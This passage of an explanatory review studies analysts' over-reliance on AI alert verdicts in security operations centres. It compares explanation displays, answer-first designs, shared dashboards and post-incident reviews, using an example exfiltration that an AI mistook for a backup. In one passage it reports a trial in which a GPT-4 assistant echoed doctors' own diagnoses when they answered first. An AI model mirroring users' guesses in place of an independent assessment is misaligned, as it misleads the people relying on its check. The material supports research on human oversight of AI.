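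Over-trust is also easy to see when it causes physical harm, as when the Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft, but a wrongly closed alert leaves only a closed ticket. If the attack surfaces months later, investigators have to find that ticket and connect it to the intrusion. Even then, the AI's original assessment may be missing, as happened when the university's analysts deleted the statements of uncertainty.

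Even a complete record may not show whether the AI's verdict caused a miss, because the analyst might have missed the attack without AI. Taken at face value, the miss rates in the phishing trial suggest that more than a third of the attacks missed after a wrong verdict would have been missed without AI too (17 ÷ 46 ≈ 37%). An investigator usually can't tell whether a particular miss was one of these.

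Unclear responsibility is another obstacle to documenting cases. The same security chief asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would answer for a model's mistake. An organisation that hasn't decided may find it easier to record "analyst error" and leave the AI out of the report. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that over-trust is rare. A convincing case would need the AI's original verdict, a log of the evidence the analyst opened before closing the alert, and an independent finding that the attack was visible in that evidence or in other evidence the analyst could easily have checked.

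## Experiments on explaining alerts

Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six US Navy analysts look for attacks with two machine-learning tools. The analysts had no clear idea how the tools produced their scores, so some mistrusted or misused the tools. Better explanations can help analysts catch a wrong verdict, but they can also make it easier to believe, and experiments in security have rarely measured the two effects separately.

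### Scores that analysts misread

The researchers, most of them again from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used a closed test network with about 1,000 simulated addresses and attacked it twice, once for each tool. Each time, they infected one machine, stole an administrator's credentials, moved to a second machine and copied files out. The analysts had 75 minutes with each tool and explained aloud what they were trying to do.

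One commercial tool scored files from 1 (benign) to 10 (malicious) and gave a confidence level that was always 100%. One analyst asked, "Why trust this score?" The suspicion was reasonable because a confidence level that never changes can't help anyone tell a reliable score from a doubtful one.

The other tool, Situ, scored how unusual network traffic was. Some analysts did not grasp that unusual traffic is often harmless. One chose a personal cut-off score and dismissed anything that involved little data, while another focused on which addresses were communicating. On average, 57% of what an analyst reported as malicious with Situ was harmless, compared with 28% for the file scanner.

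The researchers had explained Situ's scores beforehand and answered questions, but only one analyst later claimed to understand them. That analyst found the most attack steps with Situ and had the lowest share of false conclusions (43%). But the same analyst had the highest share of false conclusions with the file scanner (67%), so the better results with Situ could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that a briefing before the shift may not be enough, and that analysts may need the explanation next to each alert.

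### One alert, four displays

Suppose a laptop sends 4 GB to a cloud storage service at 2 a.m. The AI takes this for the nightly backup and calls the alert benign. In fact an attacker is stealing files, and the company's backups go to a different service. Here are four ways to present that wrong verdict:

| Display | What the analyst sees | What the analyst could check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Benign, 94% | Nothing specific |
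| Written reason | The laptop sent 4 GB at 2 a.m. Its nightly backup runs at that hour and is about that size. This is probably the backup. | Whether backups go to this service |
| Counterfactual | If the transfer had started after 3 a.m., the verdict would be "suspicious". | Whether the hour is a good reason to clear the transfer |
| Layered | Benign, 94%, with the written reason one click away | The same as for the written reason, after a click |

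A counterfactual shows the analyst what would change the verdict. This one exposes a weakness, because an attacker can choose to work at 2 a.m. One about the size of the transfer might have been just as accurate but less revealing.

The written reason gives the analyst a claim to test, but it is also the most reassuring of the four. Its facts are all true, but it omits the one that matters, the destination. A hurried analyst might accept it more readily than the bare number.

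### Rajhans's comparison

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested these four kinds of display on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. In a mock dashboard, each person classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each display, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

| | Confidence score | Written reason | Counterfactual | Layered |
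|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first answer | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Out of 96 judgements per display, participants got about 17 more right with the layered version than with the confidence score. The layered version's lead over counterfactuals was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals were the most tiring and took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than written reasons, which adds up to 75 minutes over 1,000 alerts.

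These results suggest that the choice of display matters, but they can't show whether explanations reduce overreliance. Nobody in the study worked with a bare verdict or without AI, so even the best display might be no improvement on either. Rajhans also gives no separate results for alerts on which the AI was wrong. If *g* is the share of the AI's verdicts that are right, *a* the share of right verdicts people accept, and *e* the share of wrong verdicts they correct, overall accuracy is

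*ga* + (1 − *g*)*e*

With an AI that is right 90% of the time, two invented displays could give the study's lowest and highest scores like this:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 67% | 90% |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 50% | 10% |
| Overall accuracy | 65% | 82% |

Display B is more accurate overall because it is more persuasive, but its users catch only a fifth as many of the AI's mistakes. The published figures for Rajhans's layered display are equally consistent with this effect and with a real gain in vigilance.

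The trust score doesn't resolve this. It comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation, although Rajhans calls it "trust calibration". Calibration means that trust matches reliability, so whether 78 is the right score depends on how reliable the AI is. The number of changed answers doesn't help either, since it includes people who gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The study's logs recorded the changes, so Rajhans could probably count how many were improvements.

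It is also odd that the layered display beat the written reason by 11 points, though it added only a confidence bar. Perhaps people read a reason more carefully after choosing to open it. The alerts shown with each display may also have differed in difficulty, since Rajhans rotated the order of the displays but does not say whether each alert appeared with every display.

Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting design advice preliminary. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, which deserves a follow-up. Rajhans nevertheless recommends written reasons as the main display for novices, with counterfactuals as a second step.

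### What analysts want, and what persuades them

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust*, combined their survey of 248 people with 24 interviews. Interviewees wanted facts they could act on, such as where an email came from, whether its domain was known to be malicious and what to do next. They rarely mentioned using charts showing how much each input contributed to a score. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations."

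They also wanted context from their own organisation. A confidence of 92% meant more to them if they could see which logs or past incidents supported it. In the backup example, a line giving the company's usual backup destination would expose the error immediately. The screenshots in Banstola and colleagues' study were similarly useful because they came from outside the model.

Participants in the survey and interviews also said they would accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One reasoned that 60% accurate information would still save time about 60% of the time, and that experience would teach analysts when to rely on it. But analysts seldom find out about attacks they wrongly dismissed, so experience may not teach them this.

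Rastogi and colleagues draw a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They made it by sorting interview statements by level of detail and giving each a trust score, so it illustrates what people said rather than measuring their behavior. Analysts may not make their best decisions at the level of explanation where trust peaks. The paper also mentions a pilot in which tailored explanations cut triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes and brought people's trust closer to the model's confidence. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, and matching trust to the model's confidence is useful only if that confidence is accurate.

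Research outside security gives good reason to worry that explanations can persuade people to trust AI too much. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. It also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Who Does What*, a review of the roles people give language models, reports that Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations led users to overestimate the models' accuracy.

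By that standard, an explanation of an alert is good if an analyst can test it faster than they could investigate the alert themselves. A fluent paragraph that takes twenty minutes to verify doesn't meet the standard, even if analysts like it.

### Showing less information

An assistant can also reduce the work of checking by leaving out irrelevant information. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, built a system that learns from past investigations which details are useful for each kind of alert. They trained it on simulated analysts, because records of real ones are scarce, then tested it with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system.

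Each participant classified four network alerts with all the details on screen, four with only the details ContextBuddy selected, and four with ContextBuddy's selection and the option to add more. ContextBuddy showed evidence for and against each type of attack but did not recommend an answer.

| | All details | ContextBuddy's choice | Choice plus optional details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
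| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| Trust in the explanations (average rating) | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

The gain in accuracy was large and statistically significant (*p* = 0.008), although it amounts to 11 more correct answers out of 52. Seven of those 11 came from the hardest alerts, false positives on which the underlying model had low confidence. None of the 13 people got these right with all the details on screen, but seven did with ContextBuddy's selection. People using the selection were also more accurate than ContextBuddy alone (75%), so they were not simply copying it.

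Trust was slightly lower in the more accurate condition, which illustrates why a trust questionnaire can't replace a measure of good decisions.

In the third condition, where people could add details, accuracy fell back to 65.4%. The extra information may have confused them, but this condition always came last and used the same four alerts for everyone, so fatigue or harder alerts could also explain the drop. An experienced analyst might use the extra details well, and would need them if ContextBuddy had left out the decisive detail.

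The study provides little evidence about overreliance on verdicts, because analysts received none. That may be an advantage of the design, since an analyst who gets well-chosen evidence but no answer has to reach a conclusion and still saves time.

### Confidence and the cost of a mistake

Even an accurate confidence score doesn't tell an analyst what to do. Suppose a false alarm costs *F*, a missed attack costs *M*, and the chance that the alert is an attack is *p*. Closing the alert costs *pM* on average and escalating it costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so escalation is the better choice when *p* is at least

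*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst should investigate any alert with more than about a 9% chance of being an attack. The laptop alert, "benign, 94%", has a 6% chance, so the analyst should close it. If a missed attack is 20 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 5% and the analyst should investigate the same alert. Most people would probably read "benign, 94%" as permission to close it in both cases.

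Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose displays that combine this threshold with a corrected confidence score and a label for uncertain cases. They report that, with one of their two detection models, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007.

However, Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated analysts with fixed rules instead of testing people. The simulated analysts escalated every alert scored at or above a threshold, which was 50% with an ordinary display, 70% with a misleading one, and 9% with the proposed one. A much lower threshold will nearly always catch more attacks, so the simulation can't show whether real analysts would follow the new display. The uncertainty label didn't affect decisions, because it forced escalation for alerts scored between 45% and 55%, which the 9% threshold would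 have escalated anyway.

Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a human study with 40 participants but leave it for future work. The threshold is still useful because it shows that a SOC has to decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm before its analysts can interpret a percentage.

### Answering before seeing the AI's verdict

An analyst who sees the AI's verdict first reads all the evidence already knowing it. In a commit-first design, the analyst records a judgement, then sees the AI's verdict and may revise. The phishing trial supported this design only indirectly, and the direct tests come from other fields.

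*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) helps explain why a recommendation might do harm. In an experiment with 290 people, those who received recommendations performed as well as those who worked with hypotheses, but settled for less evidence and made a different mix of errors. In a SOC, a shift from false alarms to missed attacks could be harmful and would not show up in overall accuracy.

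*First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. When people had already read the reviews, the summary often had no effect. If the same holds for analysts, examining the evidence before seeing the AI's assessment would better protect them from its mistakes, but they would also benefit less when it is right.

In the best-known successful experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people before they can accept an answer. Among the 199 online participants, the forcing designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, which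 suggests that busy analysts would look for ways around them.

*AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The designs did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested commit-first on 48 participants (30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students). Half of them answered before seeing the AI's advice. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had been told the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten cases to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

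There was no sign of a benefit from answering before seeing the AI's answer. In the last ten cases, where every AI answer was wrong, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 participants per group, the 95% confidence interval for that gap is about −2 to 27 points, so answering first may not have been harmful.

The commit-first group lost confidence in their unaided answers during the experiment, even though those answers did not get significantly worse. They replaced some of the good judgements they had recorded with the AI's wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. A SOC that shows analysts a vendor's accuracy figure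 could have the same problem if a new kind of attack makes the AI less accurate.

The performance of a SOC's AI probably won't collapse within 40 cases, and analysts have more to investigate in a network alert than doctors have in a heart sound. Unlike the doctors, an analyst who can look up the backup destination has a way to settle a disagreement with the AI.

### When both are wrong

Commit-first also makes some kinds of overreliance measurable. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance when someone starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. A SOC with commit-first records could count those switches if someone later established the right answers.

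The count leaves out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, because nobody can tell whether the AI's answer influenced the person. If the analyst also mistook the 2 a.m. transfer for a backup, the AI's agreement would give them no reason to look again and might make them more certain. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when these matched their own judgement.

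The AI can also copy the person. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors a customised version of GPT-4 that compared their diagnosis with its own. When the AI went first, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of a sample of cases. When the doctor entered an answer first, this rose to 48%, although the AI was supposed to assess the case independently. An analyst who types "probably a backup" before asking for a verdict may therefore get their own guess back. To prevent this, the software should hide the analyst's answer from the AI until both have finished.

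### The cost in time

In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant. Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 seconds with the doctor first. This difference was not significant either, but when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, it grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became significant.

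Commit-first could add much more time in a SOC, where AI saves time mainly by doing the investigation. In the university group's small test, the Companion saved about six minutes on a first attempt at a ticket. An analyst who had to investigate every alert before seeing the draft would lose those six minutes and then spend more time comparing the answers. That adds at least 20 hours a day for a team with 200 daily tickets. Using commit-first on a random 5% of tickets would take about one hour a day, keep analysts in practice and provide a regular estimate of how often they and the AI disagree, but it would not protect the other 95%.

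*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes an experiment on these questions with security analysts. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while researchers varied the model's reasoning, source citations and confidence indicators. To tell whether explanations help analysts judge alerts or just persuade them to accept the verdict, the experiment would also need a condition showing only the verdict, and some wrong "benign" verdicts mixed in with the correct ones. If a good explanation cut the miss rate from the phishing trial's 46% to 30%, a study with one such error per analyst would need about 140 analysts per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Including several errors per analyst would reduce that number.

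## Shared dashboards: design and team experiments

A shared dashboard that shows an AI's verdict, its evidence and everyone's decisions could help a team catch a mistake, because one member may know something the others don't. It could also mislead the whole team at once. Experiments with flight crews and other groups give little reason to expect that simply adding people will catch the AI's errors. An experiment with simulated security work had more encouraging results, but only for a display designed to bring out what individual members knew.

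### A dashboard entry for the 2 a.m. transfer

Take the laptop's 2 a.m. transfer again, which the AI mistook for the nightly backup. Its entry on a shared dashboard might look like this:

| Element | Example | Cause of overreliance it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Laptop sent 4 GB to a cloud storage service at 02:00 | Reading the AI's summary in place of the original alert |
| AI verdict | Benign, probably the nightly backup | Opacity, since the verdict includes a claim to test |
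| Raw evidence | Links to the firewall log and the backup settings | The effort of checking |
| Uncertainty | Backup destination not checked | Confident wording |
| Analysts' decisions | A: benign, opened no evidence. B: suspicious, opened the backup settings | Weak personal responsibility |
| Override | B: "Our backups go to a different service" | Pressure to agree |
| Confirmed errors | "Benign" verdicts on large transfers: 2 wrong out of 40 rechecked | Missing feedback |

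The uncertainty line should stay on the record after the case closes, because the university's analysts routinely deleted it from their reports. The dashboard should also prompt analysts for a one-line reason whether they accept or reject the verdict, so that accepting isn't easier than rejecting.

The error record should come from rechecking a random sample of closed cases, and should count wrong "benign" verdicts separately from false alarms. It should show counts as well as percentages, because two errors in 40 checks is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. Old results should also expire, since few participants in the heart-sound experiment reported noticing that their AI had become less accurate.

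Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues, mostly defence researchers from NATO countries, propose several similar elements in *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. They complain that AI detection tools usually report what set off an alert without any context. They want displays to show uncertainty, where information came from and who has the authority to decide. They also want SOCs to monitor whether the data reaching an AI model has changed since its training, which could show a team that an error record is out of date. Their position paper reports no test with analysts.

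The full entry above is likewise a design proposal. Its best-supported part is probably the direct link to evidence, because the university's analysts responded well to the Companion's screenshots, though nobody measured whether they caught more mistakes. Seven elements could be too much to read on every alert, so most should stay closed until someone needs them. The National Academies similarly suggest filters that let military teams turn information about other roles on and off.

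### What colleagues can add

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening. The National Academies use a definition with three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which team members have the same awareness of what they all need to know. The National Academies cite several studies in which shared awareness predicted how well teams performed.

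However, a shared understanding can still be wrong. Everyone on the shift might agree that the 2 a.m. transfer was a backup when an attacker was actually stealing files. The better argument for a shared dashboard is that it can reveal disagreements. Analyst A might see an ordinary backup, while Analyst B, who helped set up the backup system, notices that the files went to the wrong destination. If each analyst worked from a private queue, B might never see the alert.

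A shared record can also expose AI errors that look like isolated cases to each analyst. Suppose the AI wrongly clears 12 tunnel connections in a year and 12 analysts each discover one. Each analyst may assume the case was unusual, but 12 entries under the same alert type would be hard to dismiss. A shared record is especially useful in a SOC that runs around the clock, where some analysts rarely meet.

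Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, are less hopeful about ordinary dashboards. They divide SOC work into 29 functions and conclude that the ones teams perform together mostly require slow thinking and close attention. They also point out that two analysts can interpret the same raw data differently, and argue that static dashboards often fail to reconcile those interpretations. They propose having AI agents translate between people and supply shared summaries.

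That could help a security analyst and a plant engineer who use different vocabulary. It is riskier when two analysts disagree about whether the AI is right, because an agent that reconciles them too early could remove the only sign of an error. Like the dashboard entry, this proposal is based on an analysis of SOC work, and its benefits for error detection are untested.

### Two reviewers and one verdict

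Adding a second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. In the phishing trial, the miss rate was 17% for analysts without AI and 46% for those who saw a false "not malicious" verdict. These analysts worked alone, so the figures below use their miss rates only as an illustration and are not measured results for teams.

Suppose an attack gets through only if both reviewers miss it. If *m* is each reviewer's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both miss it is

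*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

| | Errors independent (*ρ* = 0) | Partly shared (*ρ* = 0.5) | Errors always coincide (*ρ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither saw the verdict (17% each) | 3% | 10% | 17% |
| Both saw the wrong verdict (46% each) | 21% | 34% | 46% |

Even in the best case, two analysts who have seen the wrong verdict miss more attacks (21%) than one analyst who has not (17%). If their errors always coincide, the second reviewer catches no attacks that the first missed.

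The 3% is also optimistic, because some attacks are difficult for everybody and two unaided analysts will often miss the same ones. Two analysts also raise more false alarms than one. In the trial, unaided analysts called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious. If a team escalated every email that either of two such analysts called malicious, and their errors were independent, it would escalate 58% of these harmless emails. The figure would be 26% if both analysts could see the verdict.

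If a team settles disagreements by majority vote and the AI has a vote, both analysts have to catch any attack the AI wrongly labels benign. If each analyst misses 17% of these attacks and their errors are independent, the team would miss 31% of them, compared with 3% if one objection were enough. The team would do better to treat an objection as a reason to check a particular piece of evidence. For example, B's objection to the backup theory can be settled in a minute by checking where the company's backups go.

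Raising that objection may still be hard. If the AI has labeled an alert "benign" and two colleagues have agreed, an analyst who joins the discussion later has to contradict both the label and the colleagues, perhaps at the end of a long shift. Each analyst may also feel less responsible, since any of the three can assume that another has looked at the log.

### Crews and groups

In the 1990s, aviation psychologists tested the value of a second person. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They flew four simulated flights with an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their gauges and map were always right.

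On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better on either measure than people working alone. Skitka et al. (2000) later published this comparison as *Automation bias and errors* in an aviation psychology journal.

The experiment was large enough to rule out the best case in the table above, in which the two members of a pair make errors independently and either can correct the other. Pairs would then have made roughly 1.4 fewer errors of each kind than people working alone, and an experiment of this size would very probably have detected that difference. The experiment could easily have missed a benefit half as large.

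The co-pilot was also poorly placed to help. They shared responsibility for monitoring but had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot pressed the buttons. A SOC analyst who glances at a colleague's case between tickets is in a similar position. Someone whose only task is to review the case might do better.

Skitka tested other remedies in the same experiment. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and it made no difference. Training people that they must verify the instructions did not significantly help either, so a dashboard banner telling analysts to verify the AI's output is unlikely to achieve much. Explaining the two kinds of automation error helped in part. Participants who received this explanation followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as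 many events that the aid did not announce.

These participants were students using a simplified simulator. In a parallel simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, two-person crews of pilots also made automation errors, so working in a crew does not eliminate the problem. Because no pilots flew alone for comparison, the simulation could not show whether working in a crew reduces it.

In a more recent study, *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang and Li compared individuals and groups who used an AI to assess the risk that defendants would reoffend. Groups over-relied on the AI more than individuals did. Some members may have taken the AI's answer as a starting point while others went along to avoid an argument. The task is quite unlike alert triage, because no log can show whether a person will reoffend. A group has a better chance of correcting itself when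 a decisive record exists and someone checks it.

### Does accountability help?

A dashboard that shows who accepted a verdict, and why, might make analysts more careful, but the evidence is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights that included opportunities for automation errors, and made some pilots formally accountable for their performance. Formal accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and it may mean that careful pilots also feel more responsible.

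*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a better result for imposed accountability. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their decisions. Accountability may help people cope with a visibly poor aid, but when an AI's "benign" verdicts are nearly always right, people see far fewer errors that would remind them to stay alert.

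In a separate experiment from Skitka's research, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (*r* = 0.66) and missed more events it didn't announce (*r* = 0.44). Only 39 people gave these answers, and they did so after the task, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour. But the correlations suggest that a shared dashboard is risky if several people see an alert and nobody owns it. Each alert should have one named owner, even when others can comment.

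The team also has to decide what the owner is accountable for. If managers use the dashboard to rank analysts by how often they disagree with the AI, analysts will learn to adjust how often they disagree. Holding them accountable for the evidence they examined seems safer, although a log can show only that A opened the backup settings, not that A read them.

### What teams talk about

B's knowledge of the backup system helps only if B mentions it. Psychologists have found that groups tend to discuss what most members already know and neglect facts known to only one person. This is called information-pooling bias. Rajivan (2014) tested for it in simulated security work in the dissertation *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Cyber Forensics*.

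Rajivan recruited 30 three-person teams on a university campus and trained them to read simple reports of network attacks. Each member received eight reports:

- four described attacks that at least one teammate also had a report on
- two were clues to larger attacks, which the team could recognise only by combining clues from all three members
- two described isolated events that didn't matter.

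The team then had 25 minutes to discuss the reports and identify the large-scale attacks. In the first round, every team used PowerPoint slides. On average, 63% of their mentions of attacks concerned the ones that several members knew about, and 16% concerned the unique clues. Equal attention to every report would have produced 50% and 25%, so the teams were biased toward the widely known attacks, but less than the ratio of nearly four to one suggests.

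In a second round, Rajivan assigned ten teams to slides again, ten to a wiki and ten to a purpose-built visualisation. The visualisation showed each report as a card, drew lines between related cards, dimmed cards the team had discussed for a long time and let people put away finished cards.

| Second round | Slides | Wiki | Visualisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of attacks known to several members | 63% | 67% | 50% |
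| Mentions of unique clues | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| Unique clues identified, out of six | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 |

The wiki is the most useful comparison for anyone buying a dashboard. It let the whole team read everyone's reports, yet it did no better than slides, so making information available to a team evidently doesn't ensure that the team will use it.

The visualisation did significantly better than both, without increasing the workload that participants reported. However, Rajivan had drawn the lines between cards by hand, based on the correct solution, so the display pointed teams towards the connections they were supposed to find. In a real SOC, software would have to draw those lines and would sometimes get them wrong. If it wrongly linked the 2 a.m. transfer to the nightly backup, the team would have another shared mistake. The experiment also didn't include an AI verdict, so it can't show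 whether the display would help a team to reject one.

The bias still matters for AI verdicts, because everyone who opens a dashboard sees the verdict, while perhaps only one person knows where the backups go. A discussion that drifts towards common knowledge will therefore focus on the verdict. To counter this, a team could ask each analyst for relevant information that the AI may lack, and show the answers above its verdict. The dashboard could also dim the verdict once the team has discussed it, as Rajivan's display did with familiar reports. Neither idea has been tested.

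A shared dashboard can't show leads that analysts keep to themselves. Rajivan describes SOCs that gave bonuses and promotions for attacks that analysts found individually, so analysts had a reason not to share half-finished leads. That description is more than a decade old, but analysts in a SOC that still rewards them this way will probably share little on a dashboard.

In an earlier experiment by Rajivan's group, people organised as a team outperformed a looser group on new and difficult alerts. Rajivan concluded that analysts should collaborate on such alerts, but warned that collaborating on every alert could make performance worse.

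### When to show the team the verdict

Showing everyone the AI's verdict at once is quick, and the verdict will be right on most alerts, but it gives every reviewer the same starting point. With a commit-first dashboard, analysts instead record their own judgment before seeing the verdict. A team version would also have to hide colleagues' answers until each analyst has committed, or the fastest analyst's guess would anchor the others just as the AI's verdict would have.

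In the backup example, A records "benign" and B records "suspicious, wrong destination" before the dashboard reveals the answers. The team can then see that its members disagreed before the AI could influence them, which it could not have learned if everyone had read the verdict first.

After members decide alone, a group can discuss the case either before or after seeing the AI's answer (Natali et al., 2026). Discussing it first gives B time to explain about the backups before the team sees that the AI's answer matches A's. Seeing the AI's answer first is faster when everybody agrees, and lets the team go directly to the point in dispute when they don't. The extra protection of discussing first is probably worth a few minutes for a possible data theft, but probably not for a routine phishing report.

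Recording an answer does not ensure that people will stand by it, as the heart-sound experiment showed. An analyst on a team might also have to resist colleagues as well as the AI. The dashboard could therefore save the original objection and keep the alert open until someone has checked the evidence the objection refers to. B could still change their mind, but only after somebody had looked up the backup destination. Both this rule and hiding the verdict from a whole security team are design proposals. The direct tests of answering first involved individuals, mostly outside security.

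Reviewers could save time by starting from the evidence the AI collected, with its verdict removed, but they would be less independent than they appear. If the AI never looked up the backup destination, neither reviewer will find it in the file, and both may repeat the AI's mistake without seeing its conclusion. At least one of them should start from the original alert.

A second independent review of 200 daily tickets would take about 53 hours of work each day at 16 minutes per ticket by hand, so reviewing a random 5% is again more realistic. Those reviews would also supply unbiased cases for the dashboard's error record. The team could add alert types where the AI has a poor record or where a missed attack would do exceptional damage, but should count those cases separately so that they don't distort the estimate.

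Analysts may also change their first answers if they know these will be recorded. The safe choice is to call everything suspicious, since nobody gets blamed for an attack they flagged. A team can discourage this by asking each analyst to name the evidence that would settle the case, as in "suspicious, check the backup destination", so that a colleague knows what to do next.

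## Joint human-AI retrospectives: procedure and evidence

A shared dashboard can help only while an alert is open. After someone closes the alert, a mistake usually stays hidden unless the team reviews it. Studies of human teams support holding regular reviews, and a controlled experiment found that a structured review helps people find an AI's faults. No known experiment has measured whether analysts who attend such reviews later accept fewer wrong AI verdicts.

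### One wrongly closed alert

Suppose Analyst A accepted the AI's verdict on the 2 a.m. transfer and closed it as a routine backup. Three weeks later, a colleague rechecks the case and finds that the files went to a service the company doesn't use. The team could review the case in six steps:

| Step | What the team does | The 2 a.m. transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the case | Draws on known errors, a random sample and seeded cases | A random recheck turned it up |
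| 2. Establish what happened | Builds a timeline from the raw logs | 4 GB left the laptop at 02:00. The AI called it benign at 02:01 and A closed it at 02:09 |
| 3. Record what the analyst and the AI each knew | Lists the AI's lookups and results, and the evidence the analyst opened | The AI looked up the backup's usual hour and size but not its destination. A read the verdict and opened nothing |
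| 4. Locate the error | Finds a step where a different action would have changed the outcome | The AI treated a matching hour and size as proof of a backup, and A didn't check |
| 5. Change a rule or prompt | Makes the smallest change that should prevent a repeat | The AI must confirm the destination before it calls a transfer a backup |
| 6. Test the change | Reruns the case with and without the change, then tries similar cases | The AI should flag this transfer and still clear real backups |

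Step 3 shows that this was overreliance, because A could have opened the backup settings with one click. If A had lacked access to them, more careful work might not have helped, and the team would need to fix the access.

The team found two errors in step 4, but the new rule corrects only the AI's. A may accept the next weak explanation just as readily, so the team should also ask why A opened nothing. The link may have been hard to find, or A may have had thirty alerts waiting.

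In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) borrow a distinction from software engineering that helps with step 5. A failure is a bad decision that people can see, and a fault is the flawed reasoning behind it. Here the failure is the "benign" verdict. If the team blocked only that storage service, the fault would remain, and an attacker could use another the following night.

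### Testing the change

A correct verdict on a rerun doesn't prove that the new rule worked, because a language model can answer the same case differently each time. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by adding a placebo. They had AI agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and handling product recalls, and collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed consistently. Other models then read each failed run and proposed one replacement action. The software restored the exact situation before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. For the placebo, it restarted the agent at the same point with its original action. The score is

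success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

A SOC could rerun the 2 a.m. case 20 times with the old prompt and 20 times with the new one. If the AI flags the transfer in 5 of the old runs and 17 of the new ones, the change raised the success rate by about 60 percentage points, from 25% to 85%.

The highest-scoring of 13 models gained 51.3 points, and none could repair five of the failures. A team can ask a model to suggest where an investigation went wrong, but should test the suggestion before adopting it.

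Any change that fixes the original case scores well, even if it doesn't address the cause. A rule to escalate every transfer over 1 GB would also fix the 2 a.m. case, but it would flood the queue. The team should therefore run the changed AI on a few hundred real backups to count new false alarms, and test it on invented thefts that happen at other hours or send data to other services.

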